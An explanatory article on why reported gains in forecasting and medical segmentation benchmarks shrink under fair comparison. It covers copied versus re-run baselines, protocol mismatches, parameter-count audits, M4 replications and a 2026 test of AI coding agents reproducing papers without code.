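# Reproducing baseline results in forecasting and medical segmentation benchmarks: why reported gains shrink under fair comparison

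## How a benchmark comparison is made, and where a reported gain can come from

A machine learning benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed task and metric. Researchers who propose a new model train it on one part of the data, test it on another, and report its score alongside those of existing methods, called baselines. The reported gain is the difference between the new model's score and the baseline score. In many papers, this gain is the main evidence that the new idea works.

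That evidence is weaker when the two methods were run under different conditions. When researchers have rerun older and newer methods under the same conditions in long-term forecasting and medical image segmentation, the gains have often shrunk. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) found in *nnU-Net Revisited* that most of the recent segmentation methods they re-tested did not beat nnU-Net, a 2018 framework that automatically configures a standard network for each dataset. A score copied from an old paper or an untuned learning rate can be enough to inflate a gain, even if nobody cheated.

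### Forecasting electricity load

Take a utility that records the hourly electricity use of 321 customers and wants a forecast for the next four days. A forecasting model reads a recent stretch of all 321 series, say the last 96 hours, and outputs the next 96 values for each customer. The public dataset behind this example, Electricity, holds about three years of such records. Most papers test on it together with a handful of others, including the four ETT datasets, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informer*, built from two years of oil temperature and load readings at electricity transformers in China. Informer is a neural network for long forecasts, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the field's shared test procedure to that paper. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, describe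 the form the procedure has now, and list the usual datasets:

| Dataset | Series | Sampling | Time steps | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 6:2:2 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 6:2:2 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 7:1:2 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 7:1:2 |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 7:1:2 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 7:1:2 |

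A forecasting dataset is one long table with C series and T time steps. The model takes L consecutive steps (the look-back window) as input and predicts the next H steps (the horizon). The window then slides forward by one step to produce the next example, so with L = H = 96, neighbouring examples share 191 of their 192 time steps. Almost all current models predict all H values at once, which avoids feeding their own errors back in as input.

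The last column of the table gives the split, the division of the data into parts for training, validation (choosing settings) and testing. The split is always chronological, with the oldest data used for training and the most recent for testing. The ETT datasets are split 6:2:2, which is 12, 4 and 4 months. The others use 70% of the series for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. During training, the researchers keep the version of the model with the lowest validation error, which is called early stopping.

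Before any of this they rescale each series: they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the training part alone, so that nothing about the test period leaks into the preparation of the data. Suppose a customer averaged 300 kWh with a standard deviation of 50 during the training period. A forecast of 340 kWh becomes 0.8 on the new scale, and a true value of 320 becomes 0.4. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. The standard score, the mean squared error (MSE), averages such terms over all series and all steps of the horizon:

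$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{CH}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat{y}_{c,h}-y_{c,h}\right)^2$$

Here ŷ is the forecast and y the true value, and a lower score is better. Researchers average the score over all test windows. They usually repeat the test for horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and often quote the mean of the four results. Because the score is computed on the rescaled data, 1 is a rough reference point. A forecaster that always predicts the training mean would score about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

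Because sliding test windows overlap, they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. For example, four months of hourly data come to about 2,900 steps. At a horizon of 720, that yields roughly two thousand test windows, but only four stretches of 720 hours fit into the period without overlapping.

### Outlining a kidney in a CT scan

A CT scan is a three-dimensional image made of small cells called voxels. In segmentation, the model assigns every voxel a label, for example kidney, tumour or background. Human annotators have labelled the same scan by hand, and the score compares the two regions. If A is the set of voxels the model marked as kidney and B the set the annotators marked, the Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes:

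$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions), and many papers report it as a percentage. If the annotators marked 1,000 voxels, the model marked 900, and 855 voxels are in both regions, then Dice = 2 × 855 / (900 + 1,000) = 0.90.

The same error lowers the Dice score much more on a small structure than on a large one. If a model misplaces five voxels of a 1,000-voxel kidney, Dice is 0.995 (the predicted and true regions each have 1,000 voxels and share 995), but the same mistake on a 20-voxel tumour lowers Dice to 0.75. Researchers normally average over patients and structures, so a few small tumours can change the final score more than all the kidneys together.

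Medical datasets are small. With a few dozen or a few hundred scans, the score on a single test set would depend heavily on which patients were in it, so researchers commonly use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the cases into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every group has served once as the test set. *Automated 3D Segmentation of Kidneys and Tumors in MICCAI KiTS 2023 Challenge* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives 489 training cases for the 2023 edition of KiTS, a recurring contest in segmenting kidneys and kidney tumours. Five-fold cross-validation divides these into groups of 97 or 98, and all 489 patients contribute to the average score. Isensee and colleagues recommend this as a pragmatic standard, but they warn that developers who design a method on the same folds they use to report its results will slowly fit the method to those patients.

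A challenge with a hidden test set removes that problem. The organisers keep the reference labels to themselves, and teams submit predictions to be scored on an online platform. In the first KiTS contest, according to the organisers' report, *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (2019), more than 100 teams competed on 90 private test cases, and the best reached a Dice score of 0.974 for the kidney and 0.851 for tumours. For the 2021 edition the organisers went further and took the test scans from an outside institution, as *The KiTS21 Challenge* (2023) explains. Myronenko and colleagues won in 2023 with an average of 0.835. (That is no decline from 2019: the 2023 task included cysts, and an average over several structures is a different quantity from a kidney score.)

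Hidden tests are good at stopping people from tuning on the answers, but less good at crediting a particular idea, because the platform ranks whole submissions. A team may average the predictions of many separately trained networks while its rivals submit one, in which case the ranking is little evidence about the architecture. The 2019 contest, by contrast, did provide some evidence about architecture. Its winners tried several additions that other papers had credited with large improvements, saw no meaningful benefit, and won by a considerable margin with the baseline network plus residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer).

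### What stands behind a baseline number

A researcher who needs a baseline score for the comparison table can copy the result from an earlier paper or re-run the older method, training and testing it again. Either choice can make the comparison unfair. A copied result usually reflects careful work by the method's inventors, who wanted it to do well, but they may have tested it under different conditions. A re-run result can be obtained under exactly the same conditions as the new model's, but its quality depends on how hard the researcher worked on a method they hoped to beat.

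"Conditions" here means the evaluation protocol, which is everything fixed about a test apart from the model, such as the split, the preprocessing, the metric, the averaging method and the scoring code. The protocol does not include the hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Researchers find good settings by trial and error, and a method's hyperparameter budget is the number of settings tried for it or the computing time spent on them.

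Two studies from other areas used explicit tuning budgets. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared methods for training networks to place similar images close together. It gave each method 50 rounds of automated search, scored every round by four-fold cross-validation, and then trained the best setting ten times. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined systems that recommend films or articles, and tried 35 settings for each simple baseline on each dataset.

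The training is repeated ten times because changing only the seed changes the score slightly. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Five sources of a reported gain

Suppose a research team prints an MSE of 0.200 for a baseline, copied from an earlier paper, and 0.180 for its own new model. (These numbers are invented.) The gain is 0.020, or 10%. Now somebody else takes the baseline's code, gives it the same hyperparameter budget as the new model, and gets 0.184. The new model still wins, but by 0.004, which is about 2%:

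$$\underbrace{0.200-0.180}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{(0.200-0.184)}_{\text{unequal tuning}} + \underbrace{(0.184-0.180)}_{\text{what is left}}$$

Four fifths of the reported gain came from tuning, and the new model may not account for all of the rest. A reported gain can combine the effects of the new idea, unequal tuning, unequal evaluation protocols, chance, and selective reporting. These effects interact, so separating them is a little artificial. A baseline that improves a lot with tuning on one split may improve less on another, so the size of each effect depends on the order in which one removes them.

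New models often combine several changes, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. *Informer*, for example, combined a more efficient form of attention (the operation by which a Transformer network weighs parts of its input against each other) with a decoder that outputs all future steps at once. On one ETT series, at a horizon of 720, Zhou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.269 for Informer and 2.112 for Reformer, an earlier efficient Transformer. But Reformer still produced its forecast step by step, while LogTrans, which was given Informer's decoder for this comparison, scored 0.273. Isolating the effect of the new attention takes an ablation, a test in which one component is swapped out. With ordinary attention in place of the new kind, Informer scored 0.257, slightly better than the full model. Across all the single-series tests, the new attention had more best scores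 than ordinary attention, 32 to 12, but mostly by small margins. On this series, then, the large gap to Reformer seems to come mainly from the decoder, and the new attention seems mainly to have saved memory and computing time.

Unequal tuning can arise without bad intent, because researchers spend months on their own model and perhaps an afternoon on each competitor. Zhou and colleagues report a grid search over hyperparameters and say that they set the comparison methods "as recommended", which is common practice. But recommended settings may be poor for a new dataset. In a bad case from metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for two classic methods to a single 2016 paper, whose implementation used only a small fraction of the available training pairs and set one key hyperparameter to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. Later authors mostly kept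 citing the low scores, so one weak implementation became the standard baseline for the field.

Differences in protocol can be hard to spot because different versions of a dataset can share a name. *Informer* used a Weather dataset with hourly readings of 12 variables from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, while the Weather dataset in current tables has 21 variables recorded every ten minutes. Its Electricity data covered two years, split into 15, 3 and 4 months, with forecast horizons of up to 960 steps. Current comparisons use about three years of Electricity data, a 7:1:2 split and horizons of up to 720 steps. Anyone who copied a 2020 score into a current table would therefore be comparing results on different data. The scoring code can also differ; for example, the drop-last bug discards the last incomplete batch of test examples.

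Scoring rules also differ in segmentation. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), an early nnU-Net paper, notes that the KiTS platform computed the kidney score on kidney and tumour voxels together, while nnU-Net scores each label separately. If a patient has 900 voxels of healthy kidney and 100 of tumour, and a model marks all 1,000 as kidney, the platform's rule gives a perfect kidney score of 1.0, while the separate rule gives 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 900), or about 0.95. This difference of about 0.05 is larger than many reported gains.

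A case from recommender systems shows how much a result can depend on the evaluation protocol. One neural method was published with a split of a film-rating dataset into training and test parts. On that split, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the method's recall, the share of relevant films that appear in its list of 20, was 50% higher than that of the best simple baseline. They then noticed that the popularity of films in the test part was very different from what a random split would produce, so they made new random splits following the paper's description. The method's recall fell to 0.184, compared with 0.291 for the best baseline and 0.185 for a list of the most popular films that was the same for every user.

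Chance affects a comparison through the seed and the limited test data. In the invented example, a gap of 0.004 remained. If changing the seed moves each model's MSE with a standard deviation of 0.003, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.003 × √2, or about 0.0042. Two equally good models would then show a gap of 0.004 or more in favour of the new one about one time in six. Averaging ten runs of each model would cut the standard deviation of the difference to 0.0013, making a gap of 0.004 fairly convincing as far as seeds are concerned. More seeds would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having little test data. For example, BTCV, a popular benchmark for outlining abdominal organs, has 30 scans, which leaves only six per fold in five-fold cross-validation.

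Noise alone would favour the baseline as often as the new model, so it would roughly cancel across many papers. It favours the new model when researchers choose which results to report. If they train a model ten times and report the best run, they can expect that run to beat the model's true average by about one and a half standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 0.003 from above, this comes to 0.0046, more than the whole remaining gap. Researchers can also select datasets, horizons, metrics or organs. Isensee and colleagues found that recent papers claiming better segmentation used a median of three datasets, and they criticise reporting only some of a dataset's structures without giving a reason. Researchers can also watch the test score during training and stop at its peak. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers had no validation set and did this. Ferrari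 Dacrema and colleagues found something similar in the code of one recommender, which picked the best training epoch on the test set separately for each metric.

### The same worry in other fields

In document retrieval, the technology behind search engines, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of conference papers in *Improvements that don't add up*. They saw little evidence that methods had improved since 1998, although dozens of experiments reported improvements, often with claims of statistical significance. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 83 variants of the test collections across 108 papers. They also reported that a free search system from 2005 beat all but four of the results published on one standard collection after its release, though one web search task did show steady progress.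 Ten years later, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommenders, managed to reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and found that simple, well-tuned methods could often outperform six of those. They called the result "phantom progress". In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found the same for 11 out of 12 reproduced methods. In metric learning, many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. With equal tuning, Musgrave and colleagues found a nearly flat line from 2006 to 2019, and the 2006 method had the highest top-1 precision on a benchmark of bird photographs, at 68.1%. On photographs of cars, however, the best newer method reached 85.5% against 81.8% for the old one, a difference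 well outside the confidence intervals.

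## Where baseline numbers come from: surveys of papers and code

A table of forecasting results can list ten or more earlier models even if the researchers who compiled it trained none of them. In *TimeMachine*, Ahamed and Cheng (2024) compared their new model with 11 baselines on seven datasets, and took all the baseline scores from the paper that introduced iTransformer, an earlier Transformer forecaster. They followed that paper's evaluation protocol and gave their own model the same 96-step look-back window as the baselines. They also copied the baselines' memory-use figures.

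Other papers draw on the same source. *AverageTime* (2024) takes the scores of its six competitors from the iTransformer paper and the later TimeXer paper. *TimePerceiver* (2025) reports errors for five baselines on the Weather dataset that match those in Ahamed and Cheng's table to the third decimal, at horizons of both 192 and 336 steps. Retraining five models would be unlikely to give ten identical numbers, so these scores probably share an origin.

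### One baseline, two scores

*SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a forecaster with fewer than 1,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The baseline scores in its main tables are copied from the first version of the paper on FITS, a small model that works with the frequencies in a series instead of its time steps. In this comparison, SparseTSF and FITS take 720 past steps as input, while each of the other baselines takes the number its designers used.

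After other researchers reported the drop-last bug, Lin and colleagues added a corrected table. They re-ran FITS themselves, took the other baseline results from corrected re-runs by FITS's developers, and copied scores for two further models from the original papers. The paper therefore contains re-run results, results copied from the original papers and results copied second-hand, and a few sentences in the appendix identify which are which.

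Because the SparseTSF and TimeMachine papers copied from different places, they give the same baseline very different scores. These are the MSEs at a horizon of 192 steps:

| Baseline | Look-back window | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST | its designers' choice | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.379 |
| PatchTST | 96 steps | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.540 |
| DLinear | its designers' choice | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.423 |
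| DLinear | 96 steps | 0.237 | 0.196 | 0.598 |
| TimesNet | its designers' choice | 0.219 | 0.184 | 0.617 |
| TimesNet | 96 steps | 0.219 | 0.184 | 0.617 |

PatchTST is a Transformer that reads a series in short segments, DLinear is a simple linear model, and TimesNet is a convolutional network. The first row for each model comes from Lin and colleagues, the second from Ahamed and Cheng. TimesNet has the same scores in both rows, apparently because its designers also used a 96-step window. PatchTST's error on Traffic is 42% higher in one paper than in the other, probably mainly because the window lengths differ, though separate training runs may also have contributed.

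The choice of baseline row can change which model scores best. On Electricity, TimeMachine had an error of 0.158 against the copied 0.199 for PatchTST, a 21% reduction. But PatchTST scores 0.147 with the window its designers chose, and TimeMachine does not match that even with longer windows, scoring 0.167, 0.160 and 0.160 at 192, 336 and 720 steps. On Traffic, TimeMachine improves with more history, from 0.417 at 96 steps to 0.364 at 720. That still beats PatchTST's better score of 0.379, but the margin falls from 23% to 4%.

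The 96-step comparison is still a valid test of which model forecasts best from four days of hourly data. It becomes unfair when a paper copies a 96-step score into a table where the new model uses 512 steps of input. If that model scored 0.200 on Weather, it would beat PatchTST's 96-step score by 11% but lose to PatchTST's score with a longer input.

The two SparseTSF comparisons also show how results can change when a re-run baseline replaces a copied one. SparseTSF had the lowest error at all four ETTh2 horizons in the first table, but in the corrected table FITS beat it at all four, by 0.004 to 0.022. On Electricity, SparseTSF's average lead over FITS instead grew from 0.0025 to about 0.008, mainly because FITS's error was 0.173 when Lin and colleagues ran it, compared with 0.165 in the copied results. They had fixed FITS's cutoff, which controls how many frequencies it uses, at one value.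 Another value might have suited Electricity better, and the bug fix may also have had some effect.

TimesNet's 16 scores are the same in the corrected table as in the first, which suggests that somebody copied them over without running the model again. This may be harmless, because code that tests one window at a time has no incomplete batch to discard.

### How common copying is

No published survey seems to have counted how many forecasting or segmentation papers copy baseline scores instead of re-running the baselines. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) covers 221 segmentation papers from one large conference, but its list of what reviewers recorded does not include where the baseline scores came from.

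The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) surveys work on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial training examples of a rare class. It identifies one method whose baseline numbers come from a competitor's paper, and another paper that copied results from an earlier study but mentions only using the same datasets. These two cases don't show how common copying is. The survey also measures a related problem, incomplete reporting. Of 57 papers that use SMOTE as a baseline, 13 give only plots, averages or ranks, so a reader cannot compare the two methods' scores on any single dataset. In the 43 papers that print such scores, 19% of the datasets listed are missing from the table that compares the new method with SMOTE, although three papers account for most of these.

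Older surveys describe papers with fewer baseline results to copy. According to *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (2020), Keogh and Kasetty reviewed more than 350 time series papers and found that the median paper compared its new method with one rival, and the average paper used 1.85 datasets. A table with 11 baselines on seven datasets is clearly better, and copying baseline numbers helps make it practical.

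Some baselines could hardly be re-run. *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2021) searched nine conferences from 2016 to 2020 for forecasting methods to test again. A method qualified if its data were public, if there was code or at least a clear description of the experiment, and if the computing time was manageable. Many otherwise suitable papers failed these conditions. Anyone who wanted to compare against those methods may have had little choice but to copy the published results.

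### An audit of sixteen code repositories

Copying is easier to study when anyone can work out the correct number, as with a model's parameter count, which software can compute without training the model. In November 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues published an audit of the official code for small forecasting models. The parameter count is often the main claim in papers on these models, which report it for their baselines as well as for the new model.

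The team chose the audit's 16 repositories deliberately and did not try to include every relevant one. Ten contain the linear, frequency-based and period-based models, such as DLinear, FITS and SparseTSF, whose sizes are usually compared in papers in this area. The other six contain models of different designs that are also presented as efficient. The team left out pre-trained models, two models by its own members, and seven models whose code it did not run. It used a widely shared code library for larger reference models such as PatchTST.

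They built each model with the repository's unmodified code and counted its parameters, first with a small program that recorded only the shape of each layer and then in PyTorch. The two counts agreed for all 27 configurations that they checked both ways.

SparseTSF is a good example of a count that anyone can verify by hand. It assumes that the series repeats with a known period w, for instance 24 hours. With 720 hours of history and a horizon of 720 hours, input and output are both 30 days long. The model learns one map from 30 past values to 30 future values and uses it for every hour of the day. A smoothing step adds another 25 parameters:

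$$\frac{L}{w}\cdot\frac{H}{w}+25 = 30\times 30+25 = 925$$

The audit team counted 925 parameters in SparseTSF's code, and the SparseTSF paper gives 0.92 thousand. An ordinary linear map between the same input and output has 519,120. The team also reproduced the published counts for DLinear and two other small models, TimeBase and PhaseFormer. Its counts matched the published figures exactly wherever it could tell which configuration a paper had used.

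The trouble was in the counts that papers give for other people's models. For FITS on the Electricity dataset, with a look-back window of 720, Ait Yahia and colleagues found:

| Paper that gives the count | Horizon | Published count | Count from FITS's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseTSF | 720 | 10,500 | 21,024 |
| TimeBase | 720 | 133,600 | 21,024 |
| PhaseFormer | 96 | 462 | 11,826 |

The largest published count is 289 times the smallest. This factor splits into three parts:

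$$\frac{133{,}600}{462} \approx \underbrace{6.4}_{\text{TimeBase paper vs code}}\times\underbrace{1.8}_{\text{longer horizon}}\times\underbrace{25.6}_{\text{code vs PhaseFormer paper}}$$

The horizon explains a factor of less than two. Ait Yahia and colleagues list several possible reasons for the rest. FITS's weights are complex numbers, which some papers count as one parameter each and others as two, for the real and imaginary parts. This exactly explains why the SparseTSF paper's figure is half the count from the code. The count also depends on the cutoff frequency and on whether all series share one set of weights or each has its own. The papers do not specify which of these reasons applies.

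The smallest figure may come from setting a low frequency cutoff in FITS and counting each complex weight once. FITS keeps the k lowest frequencies of its input and maps them to k′ frequencies of the input and forecast together, where k′ is k(L + H)/L, rounded down, for input length L and horizon H. That takes k′(k + 1) complex weights. The default setting in the code gives k = 72. With k = 20 and a horizon of 96, k′ is 22, and the formula gives 22 × 21 = 462, exactly the number in the PhaseFormer paper. If so, the count is correct for that version of FITS, but the accuracy a reader has in mind may have come from a different version.

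The PhaseFormer paper lists about 1,200 parameters for its model on six of seven datasets, and its appendix describes a larger version for Traffic and Electricity. The released script for Traffic builds models with about 38,700 parameters at the shortest horizon and 276,000 at the longer ones. In their audit, Ait Yahia and colleagues could not establish which configuration produced the published Traffic scores, so they describe the problem as "a reproducibility gap, not as an error". PhaseFormer's developers may have used the small model and later released a script for a larger one. The difference in accuracy may also be tiny. In PhaseFormer's own tests on Traffic at a horizon of 96, a version with 37,000 parameters had an MSE of 0.360, and one with 1,700 had 0.361.

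This kind of gap still limits what a reader can conclude. When the team tried to plot accuracy against size for six models, only the pair of numbers for TimeBase on Electricity could be traced to a single configuration. Even on the least favourable reading, the small frequency-based and period-based models are at least 75 times smaller than the Transformers, but the ranking among the small models is much less certain. A sample of sixteen hand-picked repositories cannot show how common such gaps are across forecasting, and a wrong parameter count does not imply a wrong MSE. But if parameter counts differ this much between papers when software can compute them in seconds, there is little reason to trust copied accuracy scores without checking them.

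### What a segmentation score depends on

In medical segmentation, a copied score is less informative than it seems. *MedSegBenchmarker* (2026), which presents a toolbox for running segmentation benchmarks, describes how each study usually prepares data, trains and evaluates with scripts written only for that study. Readers may therefore not be able to tell which data split, saved version of the network, threshold for counting a voxel as part of the organ, and averaging rule produced a score.

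The averaging rule alone can change a score a lot. Suppose a model segments one tumour in each of two patients. The first tumour has 1,000 voxels, and the model marks 1,000, of which 950 are correct, so Dice is 0.95. The second has 20 voxels, and the model marks 20, of which 10 are correct, so Dice is 0.50. Averaging the two patients' scores gives 0.725, while pooling their voxels first gives 2 × 960 / 2,040, or 0.94. Both results are called the Dice score, and someone who copies one from a table may not know which it is. The *MedSegBenchmarker* toolbox therefore stores the underlying counts for every image, so others can recompute the score under either rule. The paper notes that this makes a comparison easier to inspect but does not guarantee that it is fair.

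Reporting checklists address the same problem by making studies easier to reproduce. *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for medical segmentation studies, recommends that researchers describe the preprocessing, how annotators produced the reference labels, and whether they altered or duplicated images before splitting the data, which could leak test cases into training. It also recommends releasing the trained model and the code for running it, unless intellectual property rules prevent this. With the trained model, a later researcher can score a baseline on the same test images without retraining it, which removes much of the reason to copy published numbers.

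### The argument over copying and re-running

The best argument for copying is that a method's inventors have more reason to tune it well than a competitor does. Copying also prevents a researcher from making a new model look good by running the old ones badly, on purpose or through neglect. In metric learning, as described above, one poor implementation gave two classic methods a bad reputation for years.

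Re-running baselines also takes a lot of computing time. Running 11 baselines on seven datasets at four horizons takes 308 training runs, with one seed and no tuning. Trying 35 settings for each combination, the number Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used for simple recommenders, would take 10,780 runs. Lin and colleagues measured 290 seconds for one pass of PatchTST through the Electricity training data on a single high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 30 passes they used for their own model would take about 2.4 hours. Trying 35 settings would take about 85 hours for one baseline on one dataset at one horizon. A university group with a few such cards cannot tune every baseline this way for every paper.

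Copied baseline scores may come from a different protocol, as with the PatchTST scores above. Copying also spreads mistakes, which remain in papers that used the old numbers even after the source is corrected. Re-running a baseline from an old repository can also reproduce the drop-last bug, because the bug spread through shared code. Copied scores are often single numbers with no indication of how much they vary between seeds. Lin and colleagues gave the mean and standard deviation of five runs for their own model, but could report only one number for each copied baseline.

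A competitor's re-run of a baseline can be faithful, at least for a small model with good public code. PhaseFormer's developers re-ran SparseTSF from its official code with a look-back window of 720, and the audit reprints their results. Averaged over the four horizons, their scores on ETTh1, ETTh2, Electricity and Traffic are all within about 0.003 of the corrected scores that Lin and colleagues published for their own model. However, the re-run of FITS on Electricity scored 0.008 worse than the copied score, a larger difference than many of the gains in these tables.

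On balance, re-running a baseline gives better evidence than copying its score if the researcher also reports the published score next to the new one. If the re-run is much worse under the same protocol, either the original was hard to reproduce or the re-run was poor, and readers can see that they should ask which. Copying is safest when a third party scored both methods on the same hidden test set, as in a segmentation challenge. It is also reasonable for models that take a lot of compute to train, if the protocols match.

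Readers need to know the exact paper, version and table a copied result came from. Citing "the FITS paper" would not be enough, because its first version and its later corrected re-runs contain different baseline scores. Readers also need to know the look-back window, split and scoring code behind the number, and whether it is a single run or an average. If the new model had a longer window than the baseline, the table itself should show this.

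A re-run result needs more explanation. The researcher should name the repository and code version, list any changes to the code, and report the settings for each dataset and horizon, the number of settings tried and the number of seeds. Ait Yahia and colleagues would add the parameter count of the configuration that was actually run and explain how complex weights were counted. For segmentation, the researcher should also report the threshold, the averaging rule and how the saved network was chosen.

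*Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) comes close to this standard. It reruns TS2Vec, an earlier method for turning time series into general-purpose numerical summaries, using unmodified code, and reports the code version and software environment. Fifteen of the 16 main results came within 5% of the published values. The paper identifies the exception and states that every other baseline number is "taken as published".

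## Trying to reproduce published numbers

Researchers can check a published score in three ways. Recomputing means calculating the score from saved output, such as a file of forecasts, without running the model. Re-running means using the original code, either to test a released model or to train the model from scratch. Re-implementing means writing new code from the description in the paper. Redoing more of the work can catch more mistakes, but it also makes a mismatch harder to explain.

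### The M4 baselines in new code

In the M4 competition of 2018, forecasters predicted 100,000 series, mostly from business, finance and economics. The organisers published scores for several baseline methods. In *Forecasting with sktime*, Löning and Király (2020) re-implemented all of these baselines except automatic exponential smoothing, using sktime, their open-source Python toolbox. They added the best statistical entry in the competition, for a total of 12 methods.

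Their main measure was sMAPE, a percentage error that makes series of different sizes comparable. For a horizon of H steps with true values y and forecasts ŷ, it is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_h-\hat{y}_h|}{|y_h|+|\hat{y}_h|}$$

If the true value is 100 and the forecast is 110, that step contributes 200 × 10 / 210, or about 9.5%. The table gives the percentage change from the published error to the replicated one, so a negative number means that the replication did better:

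| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive (three versions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Theta | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Holt | 4.1 | −1.5 | 3.9 | −3.4 | 0.3 | −4.3 |
| ARIMA | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | −11.9 | −24.1 | −27.6 | −52.6 | −61.7 | −4.6 |
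| Recurrent neural network (RNN) | −22.7 | −29.3 | −30.8 | −26.0 | −33.0 | −9.3 |

The naive methods repeat an earlier value, such as the most recent one or that of the same season a year earlier. They involve almost no fitting, so their perfect match is strong evidence that both teams used the same data, split and scoring rule. The other differences must then come from the models.

For the statistical methods, Löning and Király suggest several causes of the differences. The software fits these models by numerical search, which can involve randomness, and different packages search differently. One Python package also seemed to return wrong forecasts in a few cases. The M4 organisers had used inconsistent tests for seasonality in their Python and R code, which Löning and Király took into account. They ran each method only once per series, so they could not measure how much of the difference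 was due to chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the neural network results, because all 12 differences favour the replication. Löning and Király think the underlying software libraries had improved since the competition. The shorter running times fit this explanation. The simple network took 158 minutes instead of 1,484, after adjusting for the number of processors. Running the old library versions would test this more directly.

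Whatever the cause, the published score would be a poor baseline today. On the daily series, the simple network's published error was 2.6 times the replicated one, so a new neural model could show a large gain over it without any new idea. The replication still supports the competition's broader finding about these two networks. Both did worse than a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, scoring 1.07 and 1.16 on a combined measure over all the series, where the naive forecast scores 1 and lower is better.

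### AI agents and four papers without code

Löning and Király had public code and well-known methods to work from, but most forecasting papers offer less. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TSFLAB*, counted 1,707 forecasting preprints since 2020 and found that only about one in five links to code. Shared libraries fill part of the gap, but volunteers and research groups have to keep them up to date. TSLib, one of the most widely used, grew from 18 to 41 methods while more than 1,200 new papers appeared. In April 2026 its maintainers announced that they no longer had the capacity to maintain it.

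The problem may be getting worse in machine learning generally. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large machine learning and computer vision conferences they studied.

TSFLab is a set of shared resources for AI coding agents that do forecasting research. It contains a written guide to the field's protocols and known pitfalls, a catalogue of 323 models and 93 datasets, and a program that trains and scores every model the same way. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues published a test of whether these resources help an agent reproduce papers.

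Shen and colleagues chose four papers from June 2026 or later, which introduce the methods RhyMix, StateFlow, AdaRDiff and CoRe. None had official code, and each reports MSE on ETTh1 and Traffic at the four usual horizons. All four omit something a replicator needs. For example, the RhyMix paper does not give the batch size, the CoRe paper does not give the learning rate, and the AdaRDiff paper lists the candidate settings but not the chosen ones. These were still fairly easy papers to reproduce, because Shen and colleagues required enough training detail and a total training time of under one hour on a graphics card.

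The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model. It made three attempts at each paper in each of four settings, with the same prompt, data, internet access and four-hour limit:

| What the agent started with | Completed attempts | Hours per completed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSFLab | 12 of 12 | 2.0 |
| TSLib | 10 of 12 | 2.6 |
| TFB, a benchmarking framework | 7 of 12 | 2.5 |
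| An empty folder and PyTorch | 8 of 12 | 3.5 |

"Completed" means that the agent ran every requested experiment under a valid protocol, whether or not its results matched the published numbers. Two AI reviewers checked where the agent had split the data, whether it had scored every test window and whether it had used test results to choose settings. A third reviewer settled disagreements.

Shen and colleagues separately measured how closely the results matched those in the papers. Each setting had 96 results, from four papers, three attempts, two datasets and four horizons. With TSFLab, 73% of these came within 10% of the published MSE, compared with 21 to 46% in the other three settings.

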